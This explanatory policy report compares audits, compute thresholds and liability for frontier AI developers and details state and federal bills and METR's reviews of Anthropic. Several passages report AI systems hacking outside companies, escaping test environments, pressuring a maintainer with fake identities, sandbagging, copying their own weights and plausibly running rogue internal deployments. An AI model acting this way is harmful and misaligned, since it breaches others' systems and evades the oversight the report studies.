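# Independent audits, compute thresholds and liability for AI developers, compared with biosafety and nuclear security

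## Three tools for governing AI developers: background

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have proposed, and partly enacted, three main tools for governing these companies: independent safety audits, reporting duties that apply above a set amount of computation, and legal liability for harm. The proposals mainly address rare but very large accidents and attacks, rather than everyday complaints such as biased hiring software. Many borrow from the oversight of dangerous biological research and the control of nuclear material.

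### Frontier models and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, although its developer didn't build it specifically for any of these tasks. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers and gradually adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are for practical purposes the model itself. They are stored in files, so anyone who obtains them can copy them, and can also change how the model behaves by training it further on new data (called fine-tuning). Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet.

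Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most American laws and bills on the subject set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Nobody can reliably identify a model's dangers by inspecting its weights. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they hold most of the results. They also use models internally before release, and they can study versions without the safeguards that customers encounter. A customer who asks for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal learns that a safeguard worked once, but learns little about what the model could do if someone removed the safeguard.

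In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other advocacy groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what AI models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. That is somewhat overstated, since California has required large developers to publish safety rules since January 2026. But the developers still write those rules and run most of the tests. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments are in a bind because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and the technology changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, while late ones may leave people exposed.

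The second problem, after information, is who bears the harm. A developer earns the revenue from releasing a model, but if someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the release. Economists call this an externality, and they usually expect a company to spend too little on preventing losses that other people bear. The two problems also make each other worse, because a victim who cannot find out what the developer knew will struggle to prove that it was careless.

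### How the tools work

In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines a developer's safety claims and practices. The auditor might read internal test results, interview staff or test the model itself. Bills differ on what the auditor should assess. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, meaning its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, so a developer can fail even if it followed all its own rules.

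Most laws that impose reporting duties on AI developers apply them above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. Depending on the law, a developer above the threshold must publish its safety framework, report dangerous incidents to a government office or submit summaries of its risk assessments. Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the figure early, since it has to plan and pay for the chips long before it can test the finished model. The threshold is a way to choose which models and companies deserve a closer look. It does not measure danger, and critics doubt that it is a good way to choose.

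Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Under strict liability, the developer must pay no matter how careful it was. Both rules shift some of the cost back to the developer without relying on a regulator to understand the technology in advance. However, they depend on the victim being able to trace the harm to the model and the defendant having enough money to pay.

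The tools therefore act at different times. Audits and reporting act before the harm, if they have any effect. An incident report comes after something has gone wrong but, with luck, before something worse happens. Liability acts mainly after the harm, though it also gives a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the company thinks it is to have to pay.

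### SB 1047, the bill that combined all three

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) combined audits, reporting and liability in one bill. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to shut it down completely.

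From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and checked whether the developer was meeting the bill's safety duties, and the developer would have published a redacted report. The bill would have required the developer to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

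The bill's liability provisions required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harm", so they were closer to negligence than to strict liability. The attorney general could sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not change victims' existing rights to sue. It also voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability to its customers, and required courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying.

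The parts supported one another. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. An auditor would already have gathered much of that evidence.

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article on the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* says his main reason was that the bill regulated models by their size and not by the risk of their use, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones in harmless settings. Because this is an objection to the threshold, a legislature could have answered it by changing the threshold and keeping the audits and the duty of care. California's next attempt instead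 kept the compute threshold and dropped the audits and the duty of care.

### Laws and bills since 2024

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a few weeks before the veto. Its threshold for the most powerful models is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation organization METR, explains that a company with a model above that threshold on the European market must meet the act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission expected signatories to follow the code from August 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later.

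California enacted its second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, much less than the penalties in SB 1047. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

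Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, identifies the act as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Most of the act applies from January 2027 and the audit duty from January 2028.

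Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

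The proposals grew stronger after a summer and autumn in which AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. On November 19, three House members from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws,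 despite the summer's talk of a single national standard. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Some work on liability has happened separately. In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

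### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", so a good deal turns on the definition. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

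- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss.

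Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would exclude the risk of a chatbot contributing to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate households, even though that total is twice the limit. SB 1047 set a lower money limit of $500 million and used the term "mass casualties" without giving a number. The European code covers many of the same risks but adds harmful manipulation of people, which the FRONTIER Act does not list.

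### Why biology and nuclear material are the usual comparisons

One reason to compare AI with biosafety and nuclear security is that the harms lawmakers fear most from AI include help with making biological and nuclear weapons. Another is that governments have spent decades overseeing biological and nuclear work, which is useful, can be done by relatively few institutions, and can injure people far from the site. They already have licenses, inspectors and graded levels of precaution to copy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. The proposal largely assumes that the comparison holds. It is harder to show that it does, because uranium and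 viruses are physical, while model weights are a file.

Both fields distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents such as a laboratory worker's infection or a reactor meltdown, from security, which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse by outsiders or employees. The two require different precautions, since good ventilation can help prevent infections but doesn't stop theft. They can also conflict. Publishing the details of a hazard helps other laboratories avoid it but may also help an attacker exploit it. This is one reason the AI laws let developers redact what they publish.

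The line between safety and security is less clear for AI. A foreign intelligence service stealing a model's weights is plainly a security failure, and a model deleting a customer's records by mistake is a safety failure. But a model might also copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Kodama and Chen note that the European code classes this as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees, even though no human thief is involved.

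## What an independent safety audit examines

A developer holds most of the information about its own models, so an outside auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale on which an auditor's conclusions deserve more confidence the more the auditor can see and check. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that already assess AI models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some stake in the proposal. The paper's definitions are useful even to readers who doubt the proposal.

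### Evaluation, verification and audit

The paper gives each of these words a specific meaning:

- Evaluation means measuring, characterizing or analyzing the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organization that runs it.
- Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An example is checking the amount of training compute that a developer reported.
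- An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the organization's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit of a frontier developer includes both evaluation and verification, comes from a third party and relies on deep access to non-public information.

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no material help in making a biological weapon. To evaluate the model, biologists could score its answers to laboratory questions, or give two groups of novices the same harmless practice task and let only one group use the model. This would produce a measurement, such as the difference between the groups' success rates, but it can't show whether the developer's claim is true until someone decides how much help is "material".

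To verify a developer's safety claim, an outside auditor would first have to establish what the claim means. The auditor would then check that the developer ran the tests it cites, ran them on the version it sells, and didn't leave out a test that went badly.

An auditor would do all of this and also examine what keeps the claim true. If the model has the dangerous knowledge but a filter blocks the answers, the auditor needs to know how easily users can get around the filter, which employees can switch it off and how well the developer guards the weights. The developer could fail the audit even if the claim is accurate for every paying customer, because a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filter.

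### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope in a contract. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An audit of the biological claim would be narrower, and the contract would name the model versions and list any exclusions. The scope can greatly limit the findings. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyze how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

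Next, the auditor needs criteria to judge against. These can come from a law, an international standard, industry practice or the developer's own safety framework, but according to the paper, no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. For the biological claim, an auditor might use the FRONTIER Act's test of whether the model gives help that is not publicly available. Using the threshold in the developer's framework would be simpler, but it would not show whether that threshold is adequate. The auditor should write down the questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing results, so that nobody can adjust them afterward.

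The auditor and developer usually have to negotiate access, since the auditor will see trade secrets and perhaps details useful to an attacker. They can protect this information with confidentiality agreements, company-managed laptops or a secure room on the developer's premises. The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe. They also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer, as financial auditing standards already allow.

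During testing, the auditor puts its own questions to the model and tries to defeat the safeguards (red-teaming). A model may fail a biology test because it lacks the knowledge, because the auditor prompted it poorly, or because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). This makes a reassuring result harder to interpret than an alarming one.

The auditor then interviews staff and reads internal records such as test logs, incident reports, release checklists and notes of decisions. The records may include tests the developer never published. Interviews help the auditor learn whether staff follow written procedures when a release date is close. For example, a checklist may require a biologist's approval, and the biologist may explain that she had only one afternoon to decide.

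Before finishing the report, the auditor lets the developer correct factual errors and records any objections the developer raises. The report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. Under the paper's proposal, the developer's board would get the full text, and the public would get a redacted or summarized version. Developers often have more control in current practice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR, though it redacted nothing.

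Finally, the auditor should check that the developer has corrected the problems. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both versions. Assessors don't always check repaired safeguards, which takes more work than rereading a document. In 2026 METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

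### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries to the public model and read its responses, as a customer would. This is enough to test whether the model refuses an obvious request for help with a pathogen, and whether rewording the request gets around the refusal. The auditor learns somewhat more if the developer also provides the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, since this may include the answer the model withheld or identify the request as a possible test.

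An auditor can estimate the worst case by testing a version of the model without safeguards. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which tries to assist with any request. If this version gives a novice no useful help with a weapon, the developer's safety claim doesn't depend on safeguards. Otherwise, the claim depends on them entirely, and the auditor has to test them much more thoroughly.

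An auditor who has the weights (white-box access) can train the model further to see whether a small amount of biological data brings out a dangerous ability, and can study the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. Developers hesitate to grant this access because the weights are easy to copy. One answer is a secure enclave, protected hardware on which an auditor can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that the software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

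Internal documents show what the developer knew and how sure it was. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Testing the model would not have uncovered the difference between the two versions.

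Documents are a weak source on their own because the developer wrote them, so METR also sends the developer questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. The extra material doesn't always help the developer's case. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

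### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels based on an auditor's access, time and methods. A level describes how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The cost figures are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates.

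| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
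| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; compute records; safety documents; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of favorable test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
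| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Level 1 and level 2 audits differ mainly in where the auditor's evidence comes from. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, and might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a dangerous ability. A level 2 auditor works mainly from evidence it gathered itself. It might report that it repeated a sample of the company's biological tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. It still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

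Level 3 removes most of the need for that trust, and level 4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat. The paper suggests that governments might need level 4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors can already work at this level, and even a limited outside check is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. For the companies closest to the front, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, because mistaken conclusions about those companies could do more harm. This group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They expected level 2 to become workable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting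 trade secrets and agreeing on methods. When they wrote in January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, and gave the earliest likely dates as early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4.

A $1 million audit seems affordable, since it would equal 1 percent of the $100 million training cost at which SB 1047 would have applied. Expert auditors and willing developers are probably scarcer than money, and according to the paper, the pool of technical experts is small.

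The argument for level 1 as a minimum is weaker if readers misunderstand what a level 1 audit covers. A level 1 auditor can miss a dangerous ability and will normally miss a lie, so a politician or customer who hears only that a company "passed an audit" may trust the company too much. The paper's proposed remedy is to print the level in every report, which would at least help careful readers.

### Why auditors examine the company as well as its products

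An auditor can be right about a product and wrong about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while researchers inside the company use a stronger version with fewer safeguards.
- The developer changes the system after the test, for example by connecting the model to a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Each component is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of actions.
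- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not.

The paper cites at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen. For these reasons, it argues that auditors should examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use could reveal a large undisclosed training run, and governance records show who can delay a release. The paper supports this wider approach with reasoning and examples, but does not measure how much more auditors find when they examine the whole company.

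METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole rather than for a single model. METR tried this in February and March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models and information about how staff used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. An auditor limited to released products could not have investigated this, because the agents worked inside the companies.

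### What outside assessors did in 2025 and 2026

Most outside assessors had much less access than METR had in that exercise. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had the same access as ordinary users and only a few had early or privileged access. Assessors usually examined a model at a single point in time and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. Participation was voluntary, and developers sometimes didn't name the assessors they had used.

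Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that developers then fixed, and that some work with government institutes included deeper access, such as to chains of thought and internal documents. This suggests that outside testing can improve a product, although the developers in these cases had agreed to take part. Tests can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reports that during a UK institute test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

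Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people using them. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model.

METR moved from testing models toward reviewing developers' arguments. In October 2025, it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (METR, 2025), after reading redacted and unredacted drafts and obtaining more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents during the process. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. According to METR's *Updates* page, during 2026 METR also tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. After Claude models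 broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information.

### Two published reviews

METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR could query the model through an API, and Anthropic supplied a little further information. METR didn't state in its summary how long the work took.

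METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

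The tasks were too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities, so METR relied partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. In the paper's terms, this was mainly an evaluation, because METR measured what the model could do but did not check how Anthropic managed the risk.

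The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), took place largely inside the company, where METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees between mid-August and late October. It examined how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters for safety because faster development could leave less time to test each model and fix its faults. Bot Mutiny reports that the reviewers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

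METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate came largely from Anthropic's combined index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

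The access also let METR disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The assessment came close to level 2 in some respects, since it lasted eleven weeks and drew on interviews and internal data, but it covered only one kind of risk. METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, which would have been a useful check at that level. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The data were also limited because the tests were becoming too easy for the newest models, and METR was unsure how well scores on well-specified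 tasks predict broader ability.

Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish the figures. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion and much of its method, but cannot check the most important evidence.

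## Audit requirements in laws, bills and agreements

METR could examine Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could drop part of the work midway. A law can make audits mandatory, but legislators then have to decide what the auditor should judge. Some laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 call for a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, while others call for an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework itself is good enough.

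### A developer that obeys a weak framework

Suppose a developer's framework has three rules: every new model takes a biology quiz of 50 multiple-choice questions, any score above 95 percent counts as dangerous, and the head of products decides on release. A new model scores 92 percent. The head of products approves it, and the company releases it.

A compliance auditor would check that the company gave the quiz to the version it sells, recorded the score correctly and got the right signature, and would pass the company because it did all three. An auditor assessing adequacy would fail the same company. The quiz shows little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work, and the auditor would also ask where the 95 percent came from and why the person responsible for sales decides on safety.

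A law that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks can also discourage strict promises. A developer that promises a long trial with novices and runs out of time has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, which it could have avoided by promising only a quiz. Publishing the frameworks offsets this somewhat, since anyone can read a weak one and criticize it.

It makes sense to start with compliance because the auditor has written rules to apply. Two auditors should therefore reach much the same answer, and the developer knows in advance how auditors will judge it. Adequacy is harder to judge fairly because frontier AI still lacks agreed criteria. Compliance audits can also catch a company that writes a good framework but ignores it when a release date is close.

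### State laws and the European code

Illinois requires large frontier developers, from January 1, 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied, recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Cooley, another law firm, notes that a company that first qualifies as large after January 1, 2028 has 90 days before the duty applies.

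The company with the biology quiz would probably pass the audit. Illinois requires every framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. An auditor could object if a subject was missing, but a poor threshold would still meet the requirement. The auditor has a little more room when reviewing internal controls, perhaps enough to criticize the role of the head of products, but the act doesn't define "internal controls". Cooley expects AI audits to include verifying that safeguards work, which would bring them closer to adequacy assessments, although both firms describe the duty as one of compliance.

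The developer may also redact whatever it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted text. The developer must keep that text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so investigators or a court might still obtain it by other legal means.

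A first violation can cost up to $1 million and a repeat violation up to $3 million. The act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 percent of that revenue. New York has the same maximums, while California does not raise the penalty for repeat violations.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit, so no outsider regularly checks whether developers in those states follow the frameworks they publish. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who report violations, but the RAISE Act does not, so undisclosed violations may be especially hard to discover in New York. A Virginia law directs state officials to study the feasibility of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by government.

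Under the European Union's Code of Practice, outsiders mainly test models rather than audit companies. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for large-scale dangers. The signatory is exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company also regularly reviews its own framework for adequacy and compliance.

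Outside biologists working under the code might well find a danger that the quiz missed, but they would not normally find out that staff had skipped the quiz. An Illinois auditor should notice that at once. The AI Act also lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The three state laws mostly concern transparency and reporting, and give officials no comparable power.

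### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require both kinds of audit. "Large" frontier developers, which the bill defines by revenue and spending on AI, would need a compliance audit every year. "Very large" ones would also need a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO.

For the compliance audit, the auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The developer would have to provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needed, but could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could forbid note-taking.

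This resembles the Illinois audit, with two important additions. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the biology quiz might break federal rules even before an audit. The under secretary would also receive an unredacted copy of anything the developer published with redactions. The drafting is unclear on this point, because under the paragraph on audits the government would receive only a redacted report.

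An IVO would judge the framework and the developer's governance, risk monitoring and response to any problems it found. It would assess models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

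The company with the biology quiz should fail this assessment, but the consequences are unclear. The bill would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day on a very large developer that hired no IVO, denied it access or failed to respond to its report, but it lists no penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The under secretary's regulations would have to set out when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules were lax, a developer could publish an unfavorable assessment and keep selling the model, as long as the danger was not imminent.

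### Weighing benefits against risk

The IVO would decide whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but one simple reading is

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Take an invented model with an expected benefit of $20 billion, which might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the probability is below 2 percent. At 1 percent the expected loss is $10 billion and the model is acceptable; at 3 percent the loss is $30 billion and it isn't. It's doubtful that any current test could distinguish between the two.

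The test also has no upper limit on risk. If the same model were worth $100 billion, it would pass even with a 9 percent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while other people could bear most of the loss. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against dollars, so two competent IVOs could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

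One argument for the test is that a fixed limit that ignored benefits could block a model that would prevent more harm than it caused, for example by finding flaws in hospital software before attackers did. Any safety standard involves some judgment of this kind, and the bill at least makes it explicit. But a legislature could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum risk that no benefit can justify and weighing risks against benefits below that limit.

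### Licensing and revocation

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its procedure for correcting problems, its way of keeping up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The government would therefore approve each IVO's methods without requiring all IVOs to use the same ones.

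The under secretary would have to revoke the license on finding any of the following:

- the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the industry;
- a model that it verified fails the benefit-and-risk test;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to carry out its other duties under the bill.

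An IVO could keep its license after a model's failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

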